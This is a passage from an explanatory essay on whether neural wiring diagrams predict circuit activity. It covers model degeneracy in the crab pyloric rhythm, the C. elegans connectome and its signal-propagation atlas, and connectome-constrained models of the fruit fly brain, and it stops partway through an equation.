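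The pyloric rhythm has three phases, in which different neurons fire bursts of spikes in turn. It starts with the anterior burster (AB), a neuron that fires in bursts without any input. Gap junctions connect AB to two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, and the three burst together as the pacemaker. Their burst inhibits the lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons, which fall silent. When the inhibition fades, these cells rebound and fire their own bursts.

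LP rebounds before PY because the pacemaker inhibits them through different mixtures of synapses. AB releases glutamate, whose effect fades quickly, and PD releases acetylcholine, whose effect lasts longer. LP receives mostly the fast kind of inhibition and PY mostly the slow kind, so LP recovers first and PY follows. The next pacemaker burst then silences both. When simulated circuits had the opposite mixture, PY fired before LP.

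### Twenty million simulated circuits

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder asked how precisely a circuit's components must be set to produce this rhythm. Their model had one neuron for the pacemaker, one for LP and one for all the PY cells, with seven inhibitory synapses between them. Each neuron had eight membrane conductances, each a measure of how easily current flows through one type of ion channel. The mixture of channels determines whether a neuron on its own stays silent, fires steadily or fires in bursts.

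The researchers chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like the real cells in isolation. They gave each synapse a strength between 0 and 100 nanosiemens, a range that runs from no effect to almost complete control of the receiving neuron's voltage. Four synapses had five possible strengths and three had six, so the number of possible circuits was

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

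and the researchers simulated them all.

They first looked for circuits whose neurons burst in the right order in every cycle, and found about 4 million, or 20%. They then compared these with recordings from 99 lobsters, using 15 features such as the length of the cycle and the duration of each burst. A circuit passed only if all 15 were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Its cycle, for example, had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. Of the full set of circuits, 452,516 passed, or 2.2%.

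The successful circuits included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. The researchers then picked one successful circuit and found 633 that matched it to within 10% on all 15 features. Even in this group, most synapses varied over the full range.

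Biologists call it degeneracy when different arrangements of parts produce the same behaviour. Because of it, researchers cannot infer the strengths of the synapses from the rhythm alone. Knowing the synapses would not be enough to predict the rhythm either. Prinz and colleagues also found circuits with identical synapses but very different rhythms, because their neurons had different membrane conductances.

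Only some combinations of parts produce the rhythm, since nearly 98% of the circuits failed. The study also didn't compare fundamentally different mechanisms. Every model pacemaker could burst on its own, and every circuit followed the same wiring plan, although some synapses could have zero strength. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich critically examined the study and discussed whether a database of models is suited to showing how real circuits are built. A real circuit also has to work under many chemical conditions, which might rule out some of the 452,516 working circuits. But the variation also appears in another model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes a small set of pyloric circuits, built from simpler model neurons, that all fire with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned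 more than 94% of the allowed range.

### Real crabs differ too

Measurements support the simulations. In *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured three potassium currents in the LP neurons of different crabs and found that each varied two- to fourfold. They also measured messenger RNA, which carries the instructions for making channels. For two types of channel, the amounts were similar in the two PD neurons of the same crab but differed between crabs, so measurement error is unlikely to explain most of the variation.

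*Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters* (Goaillard et al., 2009) reports measurements of both the rhythm and its components. Across 69 crabs, the length of the cycle ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same points in the cycle from crab to crab, measured as fractions of its length. In 22 crabs, the researchers measured how strongly the pacemaker inhibits LP. The standard deviation was 33% of the mean for the synapse from AB and 41% for the synapses from PD, but only 19% for the total. If the two had varied independently, the total would have had a standard deviation of about 26% of the mean. The total varied less because crabs with a strong AB synapse tended to have weak PD synapses.

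Such correlations suggest that one component compensates for another. But Goaillard and colleagues point out that they may be by-products of how cells make their channels. A correlation alone does not show that the rhythm depends on it.

### Why an average of working circuits may not work

Experimenters often measure one property in some animals and another property in others, then build a model from the averages. In *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (2002), Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues showed that this method can fail even with perfect measurements. They generated 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances, and 164 of them fired exactly one spike per burst. A model neuron with the average conductances of those 164 fired three spikes per burst.

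The failure arises because a second spike requires two things at once. The neuron needs enough sodium conductance to start the spike, and enough potassium conductance to reset its voltage after the first one. A neuron that lacks either one fires a single spike. Two of the 164 neurons illustrate this, with conductances in millisiemens per square centimetre. Suppose, as a simplification, that a second spike requires a sodium conductance above 150 and a potassium conductance above 25:

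| Neuron | Sodium | Potassium | What limits it | Spikes per burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | 20 | Too little potassium conductance | One |
| Second | 50 | 100 | Too little sodium conductance | One |
| Average of the two | 225 | 60 | Neither | More than one |

The two thresholds are invented, but the study includes a neuron very close to this average, with values of 229 and 60.2, and it did fire more than one spike. Its other conductances differed somewhat from those of the two neurons in the table. On a graph of sodium against potassium conductance, the one-spike neurons form an L, and their average lies outside it.

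Reporting the spread as well as the average does not solve the problem. Golowasch and colleagues drew 500 more neurons from within one standard deviation of the average, taking account of the correlations between conductances, and only 28% fired one spike per burst. Averaging worked for neurons that fired two or more spikes. But separate measurements of each conductance don't show when averaging will fail, so researchers need to measure several conductances in the same cell.

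### One wiring diagram, several rhythms

Even a complete set of measurements from one crab would describe its circuit only under particular chemical conditions. Neuromodulators, which reach the ganglion in the blood or from neurons in other ganglia, change both the synapses and the membrane conductances. For example, the neuropeptide CCAP switches on an extra current in LP and alters the frequency and timing of the pyloric rhythm. When Goaillard and colleagues applied the same dose to LP neurons from different crabs, the size of this current varied almost sixfold.

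A modulator can also make a neuron join a second rhythm. The neuron LPG normally fires only with the pyloric rhythm, because gap junctions connect it to the pacemaker. *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that when experimenters add the neuropeptide Gly¹-SIFamide and silence the neuron LP, LPG alternates between short bursts in time with the pyloric rhythm and longer bursts in time with the gastric mill rhythm. Its anatomical connections stay the same, so a wiring diagram could not show which rhythm it was following.

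Electron microscopy cannot fill this gap, because modulators can spread beyond the synapses where neurons release them, as they also do in the worm *C. elegans*. Modulators can also reduce variety. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* (2024) reports that moderate concentrations of several modulators together made the rhythms of different crabs more alike.

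### Circuits that look alike until they fail

Heat changes every component of the circuit at once. Biologists describe the effect with Q10, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. Many biological processes have a Q10 between 1.5 and 4. Over a rise of 16°C, a process with a Q10 of 1.5 speeds up by a factor of about 1.9 (1.5^1.6), and one with a Q10 of 4 by a factor of about 9.2 (4^1.6). This mismatch could easily disrupt a rhythm that depends on the timing of many channels.

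In *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, Marder (2023) recounts that the pyloric rhythm survives a rise from 7 to 23°C in nearly all crabs. The rhythm speeds up, but each neuron still fires at the same point in the cycle. At still higher temperatures the rhythm breaks down differently in each animal, as one would expect if the underlying conductances differ.

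A crab's history also affects how its circuit responds to heat. In 2006 and 2016, circuits from freshly caught crabs had lost all activity by 31°C. In 2012 and 2021, when the sea had been warmer, the rhythm was still robust at that temperature. At 11°C, the usual laboratory temperature, the rhythm looked normal in all of the animals, so recordings made only at 11°C would not have revealed the difference.

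*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that simulated pyloric circuits tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to their neurons' membranes. An experiment that alters only the synapses might therefore not reveal how close a circuit is to failing.

### Why researchers could still explain it

Despite this variation, the pyloric circuit is one of the best understood circuits in any animal. Its rhythm arises because a pacemaker inhibits two types of cell that rebound at different speeds. This explanation applies to crabs whose conductances differ severalfold. Researchers found this shared mechanism even though degeneracy prevents them from inferring the strength of each part from the rhythm.

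Several advantages made this possible. Researchers knew the circuit's job from the start because its neurons drive identifiable stomach muscles. They can recognise each type of neuron in every animal by the nerve its axon runs through, so experiments in different laboratories concern the same cells. The circuit has few enough neurons to test individually. Electrodes inside the cells can record the inhibition that the explanation depends on. Experimenters can also silence or kill one neuron, or block its synapses with drugs, and see what the rest of the circuit does, which is much harder in a mouse.

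### Finding the whole family of solutions

Newer statistical methods are designed to find all the parameter sets that fit, rather than just one. *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* (Gonçalves et al., 2020) applied one of these methods to a version of the model that Prinz and colleagues had used. The model has 31 parameters: eight membrane conductances for each of three neurons, plus one parameter for each of seven synapses. Testing every combination of just two values per parameter would take 2³¹ simulations, more than two billion.

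The researchers instead simulated circuits with random parameters θ and summarised each resulting rhythm as a list of features x. They then trained a neural network to estimate q(θ | x), the probability of each parameter set given the features. Training minimises

−Σ log q(θⱼ | xⱼ)

over all simulations j, which rewards the network for assigning high probability to the parameters that actually produced each rhythm. Given 18 features of a real crab's rhythm, the trained network returned a distribution over all 31 parameters.

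Many individual parameters could take almost any value in the range considered. But when the researchers drew each one separately from its own estimated distribution, the resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm. As with averaging, the problem is that values that work in one combination may not work in another. With all but two parameters fixed, the remaining two usually had to match each other closely. Some of these relationships agreed with earlier experiments. For example, when researchers made lobster neurons produce more of a certain potassium current, an opposing current also increased.

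The researchers also took two very different parameter sets that both reproduced the crab's rhythm, and found a continuous path between them along which the rhythm survived. Small steps off the path in certain directions destroyed the rhythm. A crab's conductances could therefore, in principle, change greatly over time without interrupting the rhythm if they changed together.

These calculations now need fewer simulations. The original analysis used 18 million, while *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, used 3 million for the same circuit. *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports a further substantial reduction. More informative data can narrow the family of solutions, though faster computation does not. When Gonçalves and colleagues fitted a simulated single neuron, using seven features of its response instead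 of the spike count alone reduced the uncertainty about its parameters. Even then, the answer depends on the model being right, and it is hard to rule out that the search missed a separate group of parameter sets that fits equally well.

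## The worm C. elegans: a complete wiring diagram that does not predict the signals

Researchers could explain the crab's stomach rhythm partly because so few neurons produce it. The millimetre-long nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only about ten times as many in its entire nervous system. An adult hermaphrodite, the usual form, has 302 neurons (some recent counts give 300), and biologists have had a nearly complete map of their connections since 1986. Nobody has yet used the map to simulate the worm faithfully, and when the neurons were stimulated one at a time, the signals often differed from what researchers had expected from the map.

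### The map and the hope of a simulation

The biologist John White and colleagues spent 15 years on the wiring map. Their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, was too weak for the job, so they traced neurons through printed electron micrographs with coloured pens. White's team found about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 contacts with muscles and 600 gap junctions, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The map was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male, and it had a gap in the nerve cord along the belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* points out that some researchers later filled this gap by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the rest. Other teams have since mapped about ten worms individually.

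Simulating the worm seemed the natural next step, because the wiring diagram left out no brain region that could send in unknown signals, and 302 neurons are few enough for any computer to simulate. Scientists hoped to work out how stimulating one neuron affects the others, and from that to predict what the worm would do in any circumstances (Discover's *We're This Close To Reverse Engineering A Nervous System*).

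Asterisk's *we can must and will simulate nematode brains*, an essay by a researcher in the field, recounts attempts to simulate the worm. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University presented a simulated worm that responded to pokes on the head. The group did not know the electrical properties of the real neurons, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the right response. In 2011 David Dalrymple, then working on a simulation project at MIT, wrote of being "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. Dalrymple abandoned the project in 2012, and the problem was still open in 2025. Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many individual neurons are still unknown.

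### What the simulations reproduce

The best-known attempt is OpenWorm, an open-source project started in 2011. A roadmap from OpenWorm (2026) describes the working version, which connects 302 model neurons to 95 muscles and a soft body of about 100,000 particles. The body bends and moves in runs of 15 milliseconds of simulated time. The project reports that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a real worm's.

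However, the 302 model neurons are identical. Their ion channels come from a model of muscle, and their synapses share a baseline strength of 0.09 nanosiemens. Worm-like movement is therefore weak evidence that the model's neurons work like real ones. Signals also run only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm cannot sense anything. The roadmap set September 2026 as the target for giving the neurons 128 distinct types, and December 2026 for adding a response to touch and the first neuropeptides. *John White donates his Wiley Prize share to OpenWorm* (Larson, 2026) reports that White, who mapped the connectome, gave his share of a 2026 prize to the project and believes that modern data may put its goal within reach.

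BAAIWorm, a 2024 model that builds on OpenWorm's, does include feedback from the surroundings. It has 136 neurons with detailed shapes and 14 types of ion channel, and it moves towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings of real ones. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between neurons' activity roughly matched those in recordings from real worms. Many synapse settings can produce the same activity, as the simulated crab circuits showed, so this match does not establish that BAAIWorm has the worm's own settings.

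Other researchers have trained general-purpose neural networks to forecast the worm's activity without modelling its biology. Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms, and their forecasts were accurate for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that two-minute forecasts would need data from roughly 8,400 worms. These networks leave out the senses and behaviour, and their internal connections need not resemble the worm's.

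Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, blame the lack of progress on missing data. They think OpenWorm made a good start, but that nobody had done the experiments needed for a faithful simulation. They consider it essentially impossible to estimate how neurons affect each other from behaviour or ongoing activity alone, and cite the simulated crab circuits as the reason.

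### Stimulating the neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, supplied some of the missing data. They genetically modified worms so that each neuron contained a protein that excites it under purple light, a calcium indicator and a combination of coloured labels that identifies it. They then immobilised each worm and excited one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, using a laser focused on a spot the size of a neuron, while filming the rest of the brain. Every 30 seconds they excited another neuron, chosen mostly at random, for up to 40 minutes per worm.

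The researchers obtained data from 113 worms on 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and on 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of all possible pairs. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded consistently enough for them to call the pair functionally connected. Many of the other pairs are undecided because their responses were too few or too variable to show whether a connection exists. About 11% of the connections were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

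A functional connection can run through several neurons, but a synapse count describes only the direct contact between two. To compare them fairly, the researchers built a simulation from the connectome. They set connection strengths from the anatomical data, estimated from gene expression whether each connection excites or inhibits, and made common assumptions about timing. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and let the signals spread along every route.

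The simulation was partly right. Pairs with a large predicted response did tend to have larger measured responses, and neurons with a direct synapse were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons several steps apart. But many pairs with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and some pairs with almost no predicted response had a large one. The researchers summarised the agreement with the usual score

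R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a pair's measured response, ŷ is the predicted response after the best overall rescaling, and ȳ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions score 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0.

The mismatch might have come from the assumed strengths and signs of the connections, so the researchers fitted both to the measurements, using only connections in the wiring diagram. The agreement improved but remained poor.

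### Signals that bypass the synapses

Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms to test whether modulators that spread beyond the synapses explained part of the mismatch. These worms lacked a working *unc-31* gene, which neurons need to release neuropeptides, serotonin and similar substances from the packets that store them. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their signals agreed somewhat better with the wiring diagram, though still poorly.

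The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak synapses onto other cells. In normal worms, stimulating RID produced strong responses in three types of neuron, although the wiring-based simulation had predicted they would not respond. In the mutants those responses shrank or vanished. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes. The shortest wired routes from RID to these neurons depend on single synapses found in only one of four mapped worms.

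A wider search found 53 pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms and unconnected in the mutants. Their signals were about as fast as those between other pairs, some taking less than a second, although biologists have usually thought of neuropeptides as slow. The 53 pairs are only 4% of the functional connections, but the true share is probably higher because the search misses pairs that use both synapses and peptides. Even so, the poor agreement in the mutants means chemicals outside the synapses are only part of the explanation. These chemicals may also matter less for fast signals in mammals, whose larger brains could slow or limit their spread.

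### Predicting spontaneous activity

If the atlas captures how signals travel, it should also help to predict activity that nobody has triggered. For each response, Randi and colleagues had calculated a kernel k, a curve that turns the activity x of the stimulated neuron into the activity y of the responding one:

y(t) = ∫ k(s) x(t − s) ds

Here k(s) is the weight of the first neuron's activity s seconds earlier in determining the responding neuron's activity. The researchers used the kernels to simulate the network and predict which neurons' activity should rise and fall together. They then compared these predictions with spontaneous activity in immobilised worms that had no light-sensitive protein.

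Synapse counts alone predicted these correlations poorly. The simulation based on the connectome did better, though still fairly poorly, and the one based on the measured kernels did best. The researchers had to choose which neurons to drive in each simulation, and they used the set that gave the best match, which was all the neurons for the connectome and a particular six for the kernels. Direct measurement therefore predicted the correlations better than anatomy did, but the test covered only which neurons tend to be active together in a worm that cannot move.

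The modified worms crawled more slowly than normal worms, at about 0.02 millimetres per second compared with 0.15, so their signals may differ too. Because the laser excited one neuron at a time, the atlas also cannot show what happens when two inputs arrive together.

### What the wiring diagram lacks

A standard equation for the voltage V of one neuron makes it easier to see what is missing:

C dV/dt = −I(V) − Σ gⱼ sⱼ (V − Eⱼ) − Σ hⱼ (V − Vⱼ)

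C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I(V) is the current through the neuron's own ion channels. The first sum covers chemical synapses. For each neuron j that contacts the cell, gⱼ is the strength of the synapse, sⱼ measures how much transmitter that neuron is releasing, and Eⱼ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the cell. The second sum covers gap junctions, with strengths hⱼ. A wiring diagram shows which g and h values are above zero and gives a rough guide to their size, but their exact values and the other quantities in the equation have to come from other sources.

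Whether a synapse excites or inhibits depends on its reversal potential, Eⱼ, which electron microscopy does not show. Knowing the transmitter is not enough either. The neuron SAAD releases acetylcholine, which often excites, but it inhibits the neuron OLL because OLL has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in chloride. Gene expression had correctly predicted this inhibition. But the neuron AFD, which can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, excites it overall because AFD also releases a peptide.

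The strengths of the connections matter just as much. Suppose neuron A excites B directly and also excites C, which inhibits B. If the direct route raises B's activity by 3 units and the detour lowers it by 2, stimulating A excites B. If the direct route raises it by 2 and the detour lowers it by 3, stimulating A inhibits B, even though the wiring diagram is the same. Researchers often estimate strength from the number or size of the synapses, but 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

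Each neuron's dynamics, C and I(V), determine whether it responds briefly, keeps responding or fires spikes. Researchers think most worm neurons signal through graded changes in voltage, and they have measured the currents in only a few of them. Haspel and colleagues quote the neuroscientists Cornelia Bargmann and Eve Marder, who wrote in 2013 that a wiring diagram alone would not yield "the dynamics of even two neurons".

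Chemicals that travel outside the synapses, such as neuropeptides, don't appear in the equation. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and a large screen has identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. Such lists show which cells could receive a signal, but not when another cell sends it or how strongly it acts. As of 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides.

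None of these quantities is fixed. As in the crab, modulators can change what a circuit does without changing its wiring. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023) recorded moving worms and found neurons whose relation to behaviour changed with the animal's state (*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*). *Dynamical systems show the flexibility of neural connectivity* describes a model of worm recordings in which the influence between neurons also shifted as the animals got used to a stimulus, sometimes without any obvious change in activity. In the atlas, the response between the same two neurons could differ from one trial to the next, and occasionally had the opposite sign.

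### Using the wiring as a constraint

The most direct reply to the atlas, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, reaches a much more favorable conclusion about how well anatomy explains the signals. In its simple model, each neuron's next state is a weighted sum of the current states, plus noise. The researchers fitted the weights to recordings from the stimulation experiments, allowing nonzero weights only where the connectome has a synapse. They then stimulated neurons in the model and compared the responses with those of worms not used for fitting. The match was 92% as good as the reproducibility of the real responses allows.

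That figure is relative to a noise ceiling, the best score that variation between recordings allows. If responses in two groups of worms had a correlation of 0.5, for example, a model at 92% of the ceiling would reach 0.46. The wiring helped, because models with the same number of connections in shuffled positions did much worse. Adding connections beyond the connectome did not improve the model. The model also accounted for responses between neurons with no direct synapse, by passing signals through chains of intermediate cells.

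This seriously challenges the view that anatomy and signals disagree, but it does not show that anatomy alone predicts the signals. The connectome supplied the list of possible connections, and the stimulation data supplied their signs and strengths. Randi and colleagues had also fitted signs and strengths, with much less success, but their simplifying assumptions may explain the difference.

The result also does not show that neuropeptides are unimportant. A fitted model can attribute a peptide's effect to a chain of weak synapses and still predict the response correctly. That model would wrongly predict a response in *unc-31* mutants, where the synapses remain but the response disappears. For RID, the mutants are therefore better evidence about the mechanism than the model's accuracy is.

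Theory supports using wiring together with activity. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that when the connectome of a model network is known, recordings of a few neurons can be enough to infer the activity of the others well above chance. Without the connectome, the inference failed. The number of neurons that must be recorded depends on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not on the size of the network.

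Newer models of part of the worm's nervous system combine several kinds of data. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) covers a core group of neurons that control movement, with input from over a hundred others. Its wiring comes from the connectome and its physiology from brain imaging and electrical recordings. The model switches between forward and backward states seemingly at random, much as real worms do. A later version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, also simulates stimulating each core neuron, for comparison with the atlas. Some features of the wiring are informative even without such a model. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites evidence that highly connected "hub" neurons help shape correlations in activity across the brain, and that inhibiting several of them disrupts these correlations. But it describes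 the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

### A proposal to perturb every neuron

Haspel and colleagues propose to measure how each neuron responds to every combination of inputs that matters. This input-output function, as they call it, would include the effects of peptides and of the worm's internal state. They argue that a computer could reproduce the worm's behaviour if it had such a function for every neuron and muscle cell, plus a model of the body and its surroundings. To pass their test, a thousand simulated worms, each slightly different, should react to any stimulation as a thousand real worms would. They leave out learning for now because it takes longer than the recordings they have in mind.

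The work would require an automated production line. Narrow fluid channels would hold ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope, which would scan them at least ten times a second. Software would identify each neuron by its coloured labels. Technicians would then chemically expand some of the worms to map their wiring and molecules. Separate recordings would capture the behaviour that the simulation has to reproduce. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one set-up could process 50,000 worms a year, which they consider enough to cover the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons.

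Aiming a laser at single neurons would be slow and expensive. One proposal is to use worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of being sensitive to light. A flash over the whole animal would excite about two neurons on average, in a combination that varies from worm to worm. If the chances are equal and independent, about 27% of the worms would have exactly one light-sensitive neuron. Over a year, that would give about 13,400 such worms, or 44 for each neuron, which is a good basis for measuring that neuron's effect on all the others.

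Combinations are much harder to test. Another 27% of the worms would have exactly two light-sensitive neurons, but 302 neurons form 45,451 possible pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. A single set-up would test only about 30% as many worms as there are pairs. More set-ups would help, but the project would still need a model to predict the effects of untested combinations. This should be manageable if the effects of several inputs mostly add up, but if they often interact, many different models could still fit the measurements.

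Boyden and Körding (2025) set out a more detailed plan for the project in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*. They argue that existing datasets are too small and come from different worms, which makes it hard to combine wiring, molecules and activity. They want to stimulate and record each worm, then map the same worm's molecules and connections. They would test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing its behaviour with that of a worm genetically modified to lack the same channel.

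A simulation that passed such tests would be a great advance on anything available for the worm today, but it would not automatically explain how the worm makes decisions, just as Jonas and Kording's complete simulation of the 6502 did not explain how that chip works. Haspel and colleagues, who include Kording, see the simulation as a way to run experiments quickly and cheaply, whose results researchers would still have to interpret in terms such as memory or decision-making.

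## The fruit fly: when a wiring diagram does predict activity

The worm's wiring diagram predicted its signals poorly, but models built from the wiring of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* have done much better. One predicted the responses of many types of visual neuron to light and movement, and another predicted which neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts. Researchers have also worked out how a small circuit in the fly's brain tracks which way the fly is facing. In all three cases, the researchers knew more than the wiring, including what the circuit was for.

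### Maps of the brain and nerve cord

In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. The brain came from one female, and correcting the software's tracing for the first version took 33 person-years, according to Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026).

One fly's wiring diagram matches another's fairly well, at least for strong connections. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier partial map from a second fly. Connections that had more than ten synapses, or that supplied more than 1% of the receiving cell's input, were highly conserved. The number of synapses per connection varied a surprising amount, both between the flies and within each of them.

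FlyWire's 2024 map stops at the neck, so it leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. The cord contains the neurons that move the legs and wings. Two newer maps, BANC from a female fly and MaleCNS from a male, include it. MaleCNS appeared in the journal *Cell* in September 2026 (许, 2026, *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*). According to *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026), BANC has 155,858 neurons and 41.8 million synapses, and MaleCNS has 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses.

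Two flies are unlikely to differ threefold in their number of synapses, so much of the gap probably comes from how software detected the synapses. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) note in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* that Kenyon cells, which help flies learn about odours, have about 37 output synapses each in BANC but about 200 in an earlier brain map. Models that use synapse counts as connection strengths contain the same kind of error.

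### A network trained to see motion

In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit's wiring and its task are together enough to predict what each neuron does. They chose the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion because other laboratories had already recorded many of its cells. They built their model without those recordings so they could check its predictions against them.

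The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns like the facets of the eye. The voltage V of neuron i follows an equation of this form:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Rᵢ + Σ σᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ nᵢⱼ max(Vⱼ, 0) + Lᵢ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, σᵢⱼ is +1 if they excite and −1 if they inhibit, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of a single synapse. Rᵢ is neuron i's resting voltage, τᵢ sets how quickly it responds, and Lᵢ is the input from light, which only the photoreceptors receive. The wiring diagram supplied the synapse counts, and data on gene expression supplied the signs. The researchers found the strengths, resting voltages and response times by training the model. Neurons of the same type shared values, which left only 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring diagram, there would have been well over a million.

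The researchers trained the network on film clips. A second, smaller network used the first network's activity to estimate how each part of the image was moving, and training adjusted both networks to reduce the error. The second network received the activity at only one instant, so it could not compare successive images, and the simulated fly neurons in the first network had to detect the motion.

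The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with results from 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases and others when it decreases. The models' median prediction was right for all 32 cell types whose preference was known, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons respond selectively to the direction of motion and that the cells feeding into them do not.

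The trained network also suggests how T4 neurons do this. A T4c neuron, which prefers upward motion, receives fast excitation from the middle of its patch of the visual field and slower inhibition from higher up. A bright edge moving upward triggers the excitation first, and the inhibition arrives too late to cancel it. An edge moving downward triggers the inhibition first, so it coincides with the excitation and weakens the response. Earlier voltage recordings had shown the same combination of fast excitation and delayed inhibition.

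Control experiments separated the effects of wiring and training. When the researchers kept the wiring but chose the unknown values at random, the network still predicted preferences for light or dark well, but direction poorly. Training on the task helped little when the models had only a list of which cell types connect, without the connections between individual cells. Even the full model made mistakes, such as predicting that a brief flash of light would excite a cell called Tm4, when in real flies the flash inhibits it.

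In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) made predictions from the wiring of the same brain region without training a model. Seung predicted that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and signal the local orientation of what the fly sees. The prediction still needed an experimental test when the paper was published.

### When the wiring fixes the activity

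The 50 trained models did not all make the same predictions, even though they had the same wiring and had learned the same task. In one group, the T4c neurons preferred upward motion, as they do in flies. In a second group they preferred downward motion, and in a third they had no preferred direction. The groups' average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The first two differ by less than 0.4%, so task error barely distinguished models with the correct preference from models with the opposite one.

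In the models where T4c preferred downward motion, Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cells that inhibit T4, had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Researchers could discard the wrong models by recording T4c's preferred direction in a real fly, and the remaining models would then correctly predict the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied this problem in general, using pairs of artificial networks. The "teacher" network stood for the brain. The "student" network had the same connections but started with different neuron properties. When they trained the student only to produce the teacher's output, its internal activity often still differed from the teacher's. When they also trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the unrecorded neurons came to match too.

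The subset can be small because its size depends on the number of independent patterns in the activity. Suppose the activity of 100,000 neurons is always a combination of the same ten patterns. Recording ten well-chosen neurons could then show how strong each pattern is at any moment, and a correctly fitted model could predict the activity of the other 99,990. Noise would raise the number of neurons needed. A freely behaving animal also probably uses many more patterns than one repeating a single laboratory task, so a model fitted to the task might fail outside it. The theory can also rank neurons by how much recording each one would improve the predictions.

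How well a wiring diagram predicts activity also depends on how dense the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied one network's connections into another, trained the unknown values on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when only 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When they also used noisy estimates of the connection strengths, it stayed above 0.9 at every density. These networks had no feedback loops. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied networks with feedback loops, in which the same connections can sustain very different activity. The fly's visual system was a favourable place to try the method because it is sparsely connected and its synapse counts give some idea of relative connection strength.

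### A whole brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated nearly the whole brain without any training. They used 127,400 neurons from an earlier version of the FlyWire map and gave all of them the same properties. Each neuron's voltage v and synaptic input g obey

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

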